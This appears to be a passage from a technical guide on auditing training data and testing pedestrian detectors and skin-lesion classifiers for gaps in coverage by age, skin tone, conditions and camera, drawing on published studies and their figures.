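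Their worked examples are less demanding than these principles. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. This rules out a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but allows a set of 10,000 annotated images with no children in them. Another allows labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, so a dataset in which everyone is fully visible would satisfy it. Requirements like these detect faults in the labelling process. To detect gaps in coverage, a requirement has to specify which people the data must include and how many, such as a minimum number of distinct children, shown at night and in rain, from a minimum number of towns.

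### What the public pedestrian datasets contain

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) came close to auditing three widely used datasets by labelling the pedestrians in them by age and gender. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons come from European streets, and BDD100K comes from American ones. The table covers only the test images from these datasets.

| Test set | Places | Light | Images | Adults labelled | Children labelled |
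|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 6 cities | Day | 1,525 | 4,568 | 233 |
| EuroCity Persons, day | 7 cities, with the night set | Day | 2,427 | 4,498 | 100 |
| EuroCity Persons, night | As above | Night | 2,126 | 4,165 | 68 |
| BDD100K | 4 cities | Day and night | 2,233 | 6,293 | 190 |

Children make up 591 of the 20,115 age labels, or 3%. These are counts of labelled figures, so one person may appear more than once.

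The data include far fewer pedestrians for combinations of group and road condition, such as children at night. Some of these counts can be inferred from the miss rates that Li et al. published. Every night-time rate for children is a multiple of 1/71, so the night images contain 71 children. Of these, 68 are in EuroCity Persons and three are in BDD100K. In rain, every rate for children is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only 20 children. By the same reasoning, BDD100K has 119 darker-skinned pedestrians at night and 37 in rain.

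Li and her co-authors sorted people only into children and adults, so their results don't show how well the detectors find elderly people. They did not label clothing or disability, and they say that researchers still need to label disability. Fog and snow were too rare to analyse, and in 1,856 of the 5,933 images with a labelled pedestrian, neither the two annotators nor the arbitrator could tell what the weather was. None of the streets is in Asia, Africa or Latin America, where the vehicles, clothing and crowds would be different.

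Newer datasets have mostly expanded in ways that don't address the shortage of particular kinds of pedestrian. Among the releases from 2024 to 2026 that Abbaspour and colleagues highlight, MAN TruckScenes adds data from a newer kind of radar on heavy lorries, DriveLMM-o1 adds step-by-step explanations of driving decisions, and Adver-City simulates glare and heavy fog on dangerous road layouts taken from accident reports.

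Simulation could supply any number of pedestrians such as wheelchair users, and Abbaspour and his co-authors recommend it for hazardous scenes that are hard to film. Li and her co-authors decided against generated images because they can look unnatural. Both positions are reasonable. If a network misses simulated wheelchair users, the developer has learned something useful with little effort, but a network that finds them all may still miss real ones. Cells filled by simulation should therefore be marked separately in the audit.

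### Which pedestrians the detectors missed

Two annotators labelled each person independently, and a third settled disagreements. Li and colleagues used these labels to test eight detectors that anyone can download. Four are general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four are specialised for pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). They counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box had at least 50% overlap with the labelled box, which is the usual threshold.

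| Average miss rate of the eight detectors | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men and boys | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women and girls | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin (BDD100K only) | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin (BDD100K only) | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. In relative terms it was 85% higher, so the "20.14%" in the paper's abstract understates the gap if read as a relative difference. Every detector missed children more often than adults on every test set, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set.

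The two kinds of detector differ greatly, which the average doesn't show. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. CSP, a specialised detector, missed 38% of adults and 50% of children. Its 13-point gap is the smallest of the eight, yet it missed nearly twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN. A manufacturer could narrow the gap by making its detector worse at finding adults, so a requirement should limit the miss rate for children itself.

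Li and her co-authors attribute the gap to size. Children fill smaller boxes in the image, as do the people the detectors missed. This is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show whether the detectors would do equally well on a child and an adult of the same height in pixels. If small size is the whole cause, a sharper camera would help more than extra pictures of children, but if the detectors have also learned adult proportions, the training data need more children.

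Gender made almost no difference to detection by day. At night, all eight detectors missed women and girls more often than men and boys. The gap averaged 3.37 percentage points and was statistically significant for six detectors. Auditors who counted gender and lighting separately would have had no reason to check results for women and girls at night. The gap for children also widened at night, from 22 to 25 percentage points, but the night images included only 71 children, so the change amounts to about two of them.

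Rain raised the miss rates of adults and children by about 11 points each, so the gap between them barely changed. That result is based on the 20 children mentioned above.

These figures describe people who were fairly easy to see. The annotators labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, because they couldn't reliably judge age or gender otherwise. The study therefore leaves out distant people and partly hidden ones, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars. The gap for those people could be larger or smaller.

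### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

Later versions of this study no longer report its best-known result. Researchers already had a reason to look for that result because Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had reported in 2019 that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Racist*, an article on that work by the law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that the dataset contained three times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned people, and that giving the light-skinned examples less weight in training could improve detection of dark-skinned people.

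The first version of Li and her co-authors' paper, from August 2023, reported a gap of 7.52 points, which seemed to confirm this. King's College London, one co-author's university, publicised the result in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which attributed the gap to the shortage of dark-skinned people in training images. The trade press also covered it, and IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* did mention that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

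In the April 2024 revision of the paper, titled *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), the skin-tone gap is 0.44 points and has reversed, with the detectors now missing slightly more light-skinned people. The gap for children is still about 20 points.

The paper gives no reason for the change, but its tables show that two of the eight detectors produced nearly all of the average gap in the earlier results for dry weather. In those results, YOLOX missed 34% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 6.5% of lighter-skinned ones, and RetinaNet missed 33% and 9%. The other six detectors showed differences of about four points or less, in both directions. In the later results, YOLOX missed 3.5% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 4.2% of lighter-skinned ones, and RetinaNet missed 3.8% and 6.6%.

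If the skin-tone labels had been wrong, the results of all eight detectors should have changed in a similar way. An error in running or scoring these two detectors seems more likely, or perhaps the researchers switched versions. Either way, the earlier conclusion that fast "one-stage" detectors discriminate against dark-skinned people came from these two detectors' original results, which did not hold up.

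The revised average of 0.44 is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. It comes from one dataset, which has 789 darker-skinned pedestrians and divides all skin into two tones. The average is also small partly because opposite results cancel out. Five detectors missed more light-skinned people and three missed more dark-skinned people, with differences ranging from 3.9 points in one direction to 3.4 in the other. A manufacturer can't infer from this average that its own detector treats both groups alike.

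Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by more than three to one in these labels, and the shortage of darker-skinned people was a convincing explanation for a gap that then vanished. A manufacturer can use a coverage audit to find where its test includes too few people to detect a problem, but a test on enough people is needed to find out whether the problem exists.

### Whether this applies to commercial cars

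A car maker could reply that these results don't apply to its product. The eight detectors are research models that work on single camera images. A production car may also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and may follow a person over many frames. Its maker may have far more data. According to Abbaspour and his co-authors, Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. They describe how companies use their fleets to find a network's mistakes, label those cases correctly and retrain it.

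Jie Zhang, a co-author of the fairness study, answered this objection in the King's College London release. She said that manufacturers don't disclose their software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same problems. That is too confident, because the release gives no evidence about any production car, and two companies can train the same design on very different data. The study does cite a published YOLOX model for Apollo, an open-source driving platform, so at least one of the eight designs has a use outside research. But the 44% figure doesn't measure the share of children that a car on the market fails to detect.

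The objection is weaker against the finding that children are harder to detect, because a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance in any company's images. Other sensors may share the weakness. Abbaspour and his co-authors note that lidar returns can be too sparse to detect small objects properly. Private data would help if they included many more children in difficult conditions, but an outsider cannot check that from a total number of miles.

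So the research results can't convict a commercial system, but they do tell an assessor what to ask for. To answer the objection properly, a manufacturer would have to disclose:

- the coverage grid for its test data, in distinct people, with the empty and unrecorded cells left in;
- how it labelled age, skin tone and other attributes, and which pedestrians it left out as too small or too hidden;
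- where and when it filmed the test data, and how it kept those streets and people out of the training data;
- the miss rate in each cell for the complete system, with the sensors and threshold it sells, at the distances where braking has to begin;
- the same results with each sensor blocked or degraded, to show how much the system depends on any one of them;
- what it did about each gap.

None of this requires a company to publish its software or images. If it considers even the counts confidential, it could show them to an independent assessor. A manufacturer has no basis for claiming that its private data solve the problem unless it has already counted the children in them.

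## Checking which patients, lesions and cameras the data cover

A skin-lesion classifier needs the same coverage audit as a pedestrian detector, but of patients, lesions and cameras instead of people and road conditions. Its labels need more attention because nobody can be sure from a photograph whether a mole is a melanoma, while almost anyone can check a pedestrian label by looking at the image. The auditor also has to ask how each diagnosis was confirmed, and whether requiring confirmation affected which lesions got into the data.

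### Five public collections

Many companies train on private images, but the public collections show what an audit can find. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes one of the most widely used collections, which contains 10,015 images taken through dermoscopes over 20 years at a university hospital in Vienna and a skin-cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The Vienna patients had come to a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, and the Australians typically had severe sun damage. Two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, and 1,113 show melanomas.

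HAM10000 is available through the ISIC Archive, a repository run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. In February 2018, before HAM10000 was added, the archive had 13,786 dermoscopic images, and all but about 900 showed moles or melanomas. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, counted 60,189 images in the archive in March 2021, from hospitals in cities such as Barcelona, New York and Sydney.

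The other three collections have more varied skin tones. Fitzpatrick17k is named after the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale of how skin reacts to sun, from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (deeply pigmented, never burns). Its images came from two online atlases of skin disease, and trained non-experts added the skin types, according to *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which used 16,523 of the images. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), which contains 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. The Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) contains photographs from members of the public in the US, recruited through Google Search adverts. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used 6,517 of these photographs,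 from 3,061 people.

| Collection | Images | Image type | Diagnoses | Skin tones | How the diagnosis was confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Dermoscopic | Seven categories of pigmented lesion | Not recorded, mostly light | Pathology for 53%; otherwise follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy of living skin |
| ISIC Archive | 60,189 (2021) | Nearly all dermoscopic | Mostly moles and melanomas (2018) | Not recorded (2021) | Mixed; pathology for 26% in 2018 |
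| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,523 | Ordinary photographs | Rashes and other non-tumours, benign and malignant growths | Types I to VI, assigned by non-experts | No pathology |
| DDI | 656 | Phone photographs by clinic staff | 485 benign and 171 malignant, some uncommon | Three groups of similar size | Biopsy for every lesion |
| SCIN | 6,517 after cleaning | Photographs from the public | Mostly rashes, infections and other non-tumours | Varied but not balanced | Not stated by Kunwor and colleagues |

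The auditor should ask for the list of image files a developer used, because a collection's name doesn't identify them exactly. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists HAM10000 with 11,526 images, a count that probably includes about 1,500 test images from a 2018 competition.

Totals can also hide a link between camera and diagnosis. In HAM10000, 3,954 images come from a MoleMax camera that the Vienna hospital used to monitor patients' moles over time, and only 24 of them (0.6%) show melanomas. Another 3,363 images come from the hospital's main database, most taken with a different camera, and 680 of them (20%) show melanomas. A network that learned to recognise MoleMax images and never called one a melanoma would be right about melanoma in 99.4% of them. Tschandl and his co-authors cropped the images to a common size, but other traces of the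 device may remain. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) note in *CAMEO* that dermoscopes darken the corners of an image in a pattern that differs between devices. The audit should therefore count diagnoses separately for each camera.

### What the collections don't record

Wen and his co-authors searched for every public set of skin-cancer images and found 21 that anyone could download, containing 106,950 images. About three-quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body. Only 2.1% came with a Fitzpatrick skin type and 1.3% with the patient's ethnicity. Including one set that reported skin types only as totals, the reviewers found 2,436 images of known skin type, of which ten showed type V and one showed type VI.

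Seven of the 21 sets had no listed country of origin. Eleven of the other 14 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa. Nine sets had no information on the camera, and 17 had none on whether anyone had edited the images. Only eight included the number of patients. Together they had 48,419 images of 5,130 people, or more than nine images per person, so counting images exaggerates coverage, as it does with video of pedestrians.

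The review also reports that in every dataset that included the reason the pictures were taken, they came from specialist clinics. That may be slightly too strong, because Tschandl and his co-authors describe the Australian practice as primary care. But that practice was devoted to skin cancer, in a region where the disease is common, so it was very different from an ordinary family doctor's practice. A manufacturer of the referral product described earlier would need images from ordinary practices.

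These counts date from 2021. DDI and SCIN appeared later, as did DermaCon-IN, a dataset of skin disorders in Indian patients that Kunwor and her co-authors list. A product trained on the older datasets still has the gaps in those datasets.

### How three networks scored on light and dark skin

Daneshjou and her co-authors built DDI to compare light and dark skin fairly. They began with biopsied lesions on skin of types V and VI. For each, they looked for a lesion on type I or II skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three-year period. This gave 207 images of dark skin (48 malignant) and 208 of light skin (49 malignant). They did not match the 241 images of types III and IV this way.

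They tested three networks. ModelDerm was available online, DeepDerm was a reconstruction of a well-known 2017 network, and the third was trained on HAM10000. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| AUC | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test data | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
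| DDI, all images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| DDI, types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DDI, types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| DDI, common diseases only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| After fine-tuning, types I–II | not possible | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| After fine-tuning, types V–VI | not possible | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three networks did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing. At the thresholds set on their original data, ModelDerm's sensitivity was 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin, and DeepDerm's was 69% (about 34 of 49 cancers) and 23% (about 11 of 48). The HAM10000 network called most lesions benign whatever the skin tone, so its threshold was useless here, even though it was the best of the three at ranking cancers above benign lesions.

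However, most of the fall from the original scores also occurred on light skin. ModelDerm's score dropped by about 0.29 on types I and II, while its gap between light and dark skin was 0.09. Uncommon diseases explain part of the fall. Without them, all three networks improved and ModelDerm showed no gap between skin tones. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), argues that differences between hospitals are a less likely cause, because DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites. The type of image may matter more for the HAM10000 network, which was trained only on dermoscopic images.

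The researchers could fine-tune (train further on new data) only the two networks whose internal settings they had. Fine-tuning on DDI images closed the gap in both. Training methods meant to make DeepDerm fairer had not reduced the gap, which suggests that the network needed different data. But the new training images came from the same clinics and the same kind of phone as the test images, so the networks may also have learned features specific to those clinics and that kind of phone. A manufacturer could not assume the same improvement in another country's hospitals.

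DDI is also small. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled several studies and estimated that AUC was 0.07 higher for light skin. This gap is smaller than any of the three above.

### Separating skin tone from disease mix

A clinic with more dark-skinned patients may also see different diseases, so a network can fail there because of either the skin tones or the diseases. Kunwor and her co-authors tried to separate these two effects in a September 2026 study. They trained a network on 35,346 images from HAM10000 and the 2019 ISIC competition, then compared it with DermLIP and MONET, which were trained on large collections of skin images and text, and DINOv3, which was trained on general photographs.

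The researchers froze each network, used it only to convert images into lists of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They measured the effect of skin tone by having the classifier separate malignant from benign lesions in DDI, where the mix of diagnoses is similar across skin tones. For the effect of disease mix, the classifier sorted SCIN images into seven categories, such as inflammatory and infectious. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes.

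| Network | Familiar lesions, 8 classes | SCIN, 7 categories | DDI: best skin-tone group minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on HAM10000 and ISIC | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer-trained network's score fell by 0.41 when the diseases changed, to not far above the 0.14 that guessing would give. The gap between skin tones was about a third as large and had no consistent direction, since the cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

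A network can be expected to do badly on diseases it never saw, so the researchers also ran a check that involves no trained classifier. For each image, they found the ten images that the network represented most similarly and counted how many had the same diagnosis. The cancer-trained network beat chance by 0.42 on familiar lesions but by only 0.06 on SCIN. On SCIN, DermLIP beat chance by 0.23, and DINOv3, which had no special training in dermatology, did so by 0.16. The cancer-trained network therefore barely distinguished eczema and ringworm, in addition to lacking names for them.

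The size of the disease effect is less certain than it appears from the table. The cancer-trained network learned from dermoscopic images, while SCIN consists of photographs from the public, so the drop of 0.41 reflects a change of camera as well as disease. The training total is simply the sum of two collections, and the paper does not mention removing duplicates, although Wen and his co-authors found that ISIC competitions reuse earlier images. If copies of the same image ended up in both the training and test portions, the score of 0.62 and the drop are both too high.

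The skin-tone result is even weaker. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can't be negative, so chance alone produces one. The test portion of DDI had only 55 to 77 images per group, perhaps 15 to 25 of them malignant. With so few images, a network that was equally good on every skin tone would typically show a gap of about 0.1. But the uncertainty ranges reach as high as 0.31, so a serious gap is also possible. Kunwor and her co-authors acknowledge that this part of the study is too small for strong claims about direction.

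The study also cannot show whether an unfamiliar disease is especially hard to recognise on dark skin, because it scored DDI on two classes and SCIN on seven, and the results cannot be combined. Answering that question would take a dataset with skin tone and disease labelled together under one set of categories.

Which gaps in the data matter most depends on the product. An app that invites people to photograph any mark on their skin will receive many rashes, and more pictures of moles on dark skin won't prepare it for them. A referral product restricted to pigmented lesions will receive fewer rashes, so its developer should worry more about the uncommon tumours that lowered scores in DDI, but should still measure sensitivity on dark skin directly.

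### Gaps that a count of skin tones misses

Body site is one such gap. HAM10000 excludes lesions in the eye, under the nails and on mucous membranes such as the lips. The invented referral product has similar exclusions, but its intended use covers palms and soles. People with dark skin have a larger share of their melanomas on palms, soles and under nails than other people do. A manufacturer could fill a quota for dark skin with photographs of arms and backs, and still have almost no melanomas from palms, soles or nails. Excluding nails from the intended use also means that dark-skinned patients are unable to use the product more often than others are.

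Attia and Mukherjee's method, CAMEO, changes the skin tone around a lesion in an image without altering the lesion. This is a good way to check whether the surrounding skin tone affects a network's output, but it adds no information about how melanomas look on dark-skinned patients or where on the body they grow.

Some melanomas have no pigment and may look like a harmless pink spot. HAM10000 excludes them. Even if the product is intended only for pigmented lesions, a nurse with a worried patient may well photograph a pink lump. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, recommends that new datasets include darker skin, rare lesions, and lesions on the palms, soles and mucous membranes. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, also a 2026 review, reports that entrants to the 2019 ISIC competition had particular difficulty with diagnoses missing from their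 training data.

The data also have gaps in which cameras were used and who took the pictures. Tschandl and his co-authors removed blurred and insufficiently magnified pictures, and warn that the public's images may look different from those they kept. The 2025 meta-analysis found that performance was lowest in smartphone settings. DDI contains phone photographs, but clinic staff routinely took them from about 15 centimetres away. SCIN's photographs come from the public, but few of them show tumours. None of the five collections has a large set of biopsy-proven melanomas photographed by the patients themselves, which a consumer product needs for its test.

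### Lesions that nobody biopsied

Castro and his co-authors describe selection by biopsy, which leaves few easy benign cases in a dataset such as DDI. In DDI, 26% of the lesions are malignant, but the share would be far lower among all the marks that people might photograph.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 benign lesions and biopsies the 100 that look most worrying. A classifier correctly classifies as benign 50 of those 100 and 855 of the other 900. Its specificity is 50% on the biopsied lesions but 90.5% on all of them. Daneshjou and her co-authors defend their selection by arguing that an algorithm may be used on lesions of this kind. That is reasonable for a product that helps doctors decide whether to take a biopsy, but test data for a consumer app would also need to include the other 900.

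Measured sensitivity can be too high when doctors miss some melanomas. A melanoma that a doctor mistakes for a harmless mole and never biopsies won't appear among the confirmed cancers. The test then measures sensitivity only on melanomas that some doctor suspected, which are probably easier to detect.

The HAM10000 team dealt with part of this by accepting other kinds of proof. They counted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or 18 months. They also accepted typical benign lesions when two authors independently gave the same clear diagnosis. This added many easy cases, but it also created the link between the MoleMax camera and benign moles. The team left out lesions whose pathology report was uncertain, such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ", so a network's score on HAM10000 does not reflect performance on some of the cases that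 a clinic would find hardest. The DDI team settled some borderline cases with further laboratory tests and kept them.

Diagnosing from photographs alone avoids the selection but gives less reliable labels. Three dermatologists who judged the DDI images by eye missed more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. If a developer had used their opinions as labels, more cancers would have been mislabelled among dark-skinned patients, and a test scored against the same opinions would not have revealed the errors.

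### Errors in the skin-tone labels

An auditor who counts dark-skinned patients relies on somebody's method of deciding who they are. There are three common methods.

| Label | What it describes | How testers assign it | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick type | Reaction to sun, six steps | A clinician assesses the patient, or someone judges from a photograph | Reaction to sun is only loosely related to colour; types judged from photographs are unreliable |
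| Monk scale | Visible skin tone, ten steps | People compare photographs with reference pictures | Neighbouring tones look alike; strong light can make dark skin look pale |
| Measured colour | Lightness and yellowness of the pixels | Software calculates it | Shadow, hair, camera settings and editing change the result |

The 2026 review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone and that researchers have questioned its repeatability. The quality of the labels also depends on who assigns them. Two dermatologists labelled DDI using the photographs and notes from the patient's visit, while non-experts labelled Fitzpatrick17k from the photographs alone. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* merged Fitzpatrick17k's six types into three pairs because of the expected labelling errors. *Skin Type Diversity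 in Skin Lesion Datasets* observes that DDI also gives only three groups, so a balanced total for types V and VI could still include very few patients of type VI.

The Monk scale describes how skin looks, which is closer to what a network receives. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) used it to label photographs of 3,564 people's faces. Annotators followed a ten-page protocol and compared several pictures of each person with reference examples. On a sample of 1,000 people, they chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but their choices were within one step of each other 88% of the time. An audit can therefore use the scale to group people into broad bands, but a count for a single tone is unreliable. A close-up of a lesion also shows much less skin to judge by than these photographs of faces.

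Measured colour looks more objective. The usual measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin in the image, and b* is its colour's position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. If a patch of skin has an L* of 70 and a b* of 15, the angle is 53 degrees. If a shadow lowers L* to 55 and changes nothing else, the angle falls to 18 degrees, although the patient is the same. Matias and his co-authors note that the measure works well with colour-calibrated equipment, but few datasets were collected with it. In HAM10000, an expert brightened underexposed images and corrected yellow and green casts by hand, so the measured colour partly reflects those corrections.

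Attia and Mukherjee tried to sort their HAM10000 test images by this angle, but they found that many of the images labelled "Dark" were dark because of shadows, hair, imaging faults or the lesion's own pigment. They do not say how many. They abandoned the measure and reported no results by group.

Even a small rate of labeling errors can badly distort the figures for a rare group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have dark skin, and the software labels all of them correctly but also labels 2% of the others as dark-skinned. Then 196 of the 396 patients in the "dark" group, nearly half, have light skin. If the network is right for 90% of light-skinned patients and 60% of dark-skinned ones, its measured accuracy for the "dark" group will be about 75%. The audit will count almost twice as many dark-skinned patients as there are, and the test will show about half the true gap in accuracy.

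Attia and Mukherjee tested their baseline network on 100 ISIC images of darker-skinned patients, half of which showed melanomas. Its accuracy was 64.0%, down from 84.8% on HAM10000. They then set aside 37 images whose features differed too much from the training data, and accuracy on the other 63 was 81.0%, so the network was right on only about 13 of the 37. They argue that it is unfair to count such failures against the model. Separating out these images helps a developer find the cause of the failures, but an auditor should count all 37, because patients whose images differ from the training data will still use the product.

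For new data, the most dependable approach is to record skin tone during the clinic visit, with a colour-measuring instrument or a reference chart under standard lighting, and to note the Fitzpatrick type separately. For old data, two people should label a sample independently so that the auditor can report how often they disagree. Someone should also look through every image in the rarest groups, which would take an afternoon for most existing collections.

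## Testing the network outside its training domain

The audits in the last two sections show which people, places and cameras are missing from the data, but not how the network performs on them. To measure that, a tester has to run the network outside its training domain. These tests also pick up differences that an audit would miss, because nobody can list everything that changes from one city or clinic to the next.

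### Five kinds of test

A tester would normally check first whether performance falls in a new place, then look for the cause, and finally test the network on classes it wasn't trained to recognize.

| Test | What changes | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sites | Streets or clinics, within one data-collection project | The network does not depend on the particular sites it learned from | It has learned details of those sites, and probably needs more of them |
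| External validation on another dataset | Place, equipment, people and often labelling rules, all at once | The network works in one more setting | Something in the new setting causes errors, but the score does not show what |
| Stress test of one factor | One condition, such as light or camera | Performance holds over the range tested | That condition matters, and by how much |
| Simulated or edited images | One detail of a picture | The network ignores that detail, at least in artificial form | The detail affects the output, and real examples are needed to confirm it |
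| Classes absent from training | The object or disease itself | The product responds safely to the unfamiliar examples tried | It can turn an unfamiliar case into a harmful decision |

For a test on held-out sites, a developer who filmed in ten cities might train on eight and test on the other two. The cameras and labelling rules stay the same, so this is usually the easiest of the five tests to pass. A developer with too few sites to spare can train the network several times, holding out a different site for testing each time. This shows how well the design works at a new site, but the developer will probably ship another network, trained on all the sites, that nobody has tested at a new one.

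External validation uses data from sites, devices or populations not used in development. When Kunwor and her co-authors tested their cancer-trained network on SCIN, the diseases, cameras and photographers all differed from those in the training data, so the fall in its score had several possible causes.

A stress test separates such causes by varying one condition. A car maker might film the same volunteers crossing the same street at noon, at dusk and after dark. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to build a stress test. The tester can split an existing test set by an attribute such as skin type, collect a new set that differs in one respect, or alter one detail of each image and compare the outputs for the two versions. Splitting an existing set takes the least work, but the groups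 usually differ in other ways too. In a split by age, for example, children also appear smaller in the image than adults.

Pairs of images that differ in one feature are particularly good at revealing shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-lesion network that relied strongly on surgical ink around lesions that doctors had judged to be cancerous. Because the ink reflects a doctor's opinion, a network that uses it will score better on more images from the same clinic. The ink will be missing when a product screens patients before any doctor has seen them. To check for this shortcut, a tester can photograph a lesion, draw on the skin beside it and photograph it again. If the malignancy score rises, the ink is responsible, because the lesion hasn't changed. A network that passes this test may still rely on hair, rulers or the dark corners that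 some dermoscopes produce.

Editing ink into existing photographs of skin lesions is quicker than photographing each lesion with and without ink, and simulation can show a child stepping out from behind a parked car without endangering a real child. But a network may respond to traces of the editing, or detect simulated people more easily than real ones. Testing on a few pairs of real images is a useful way to check for these problems.

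The last test uses classes absent from the training data. A classifier trained on eight diagnoses divides its score among those eight, so it will give one of their names to a ninth disease. Entrants in the 2019 ISIC competition struggled with such diagnoses. Since the name will be wrong, the tester should score the decision that follows from it. A referral product that calls a rare skin cancer "melanoma" still sends the patient to a specialist, but if it calls the same cancer a mole, the patient goes home. If it calls a harmless growth melanoma, the patient has an unnecessary appointment. Some products can also decline to judge an unfamiliar image, which is safe if somebody then examines the patient.

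### Pedestrian detectors in another city

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, the best-known external validation of pedestrian detectors, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on one public dataset and tested them on another. The datasets included Caltech, which is ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in and around Germany and shows about 20 times as many people per image. The scores are log-average miss rates, in percent, for people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

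| Detector | Tested on Caltech, trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet (specialised) | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP (specialised) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| ALFNet (specialised) | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| Older Faster R-CNN, adapted for pedestrians | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
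| PRNet (specialised) | not tested | 10.7 | 10.8 | not tested |
| Older Faster R-CNN, unadapted | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| Newer Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

Four of the specialised detectors made more than twice as many errors on Caltech when trained on CityPersons as when trained on Caltech itself. The error rate of Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, rose from 6.2% to 8.8%. Hasan and colleagues call the two results comparable, though the increase is about 40%.

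These comparisons keep the test images the same and change only the training data. Comparing a detector's scores on its own dataset and an external one could easily hide the problem if the external test is easier. Caltech is easier than CityPersons, so CSP trained on CityPersons scores almost the same on both, 12.1% on Caltech and 11.0% on CityPersons, although CSP trained on Caltech scores 5.0% there. An external score therefore needs a reference, such as the score of a network trained on local data or of a person doing the same task.

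Every detector did badly when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN, which had roughly held up on Caltech's Los Angeles footage, had a miss rate of 36.5% on CityPersons' European images, more than three times its rate when trained on CityPersons.

Hasan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that researchers had fitted the specialised designs too closely to popular benchmarks, for example by choosing the sizes and proportions of the detector's preset boxes to suit one dataset. The two older versions of Faster R-CNN differ only in such adaptations. When both were trained on CityPersons, the adapted version had a lower miss rate on CityPersons (15.4% versus 24.1%) but a higher one on Caltech (21.1% versus 17.6%). When both were trained on Caltech, however, the adapted version did better on both datasets.

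Results on EuroCity Persons weaken this explanation further. CSP missed 19.4% of people there when trained on that dataset and 19.6% when trained on CityPersons. The same change in training data raised Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 6.9% to 17.4%. Cascade R-CNN still missed fewer people than CSP, but its error more than doubled, the kind of increase that indicated poor generalisation in the specialised detectors on Caltech.

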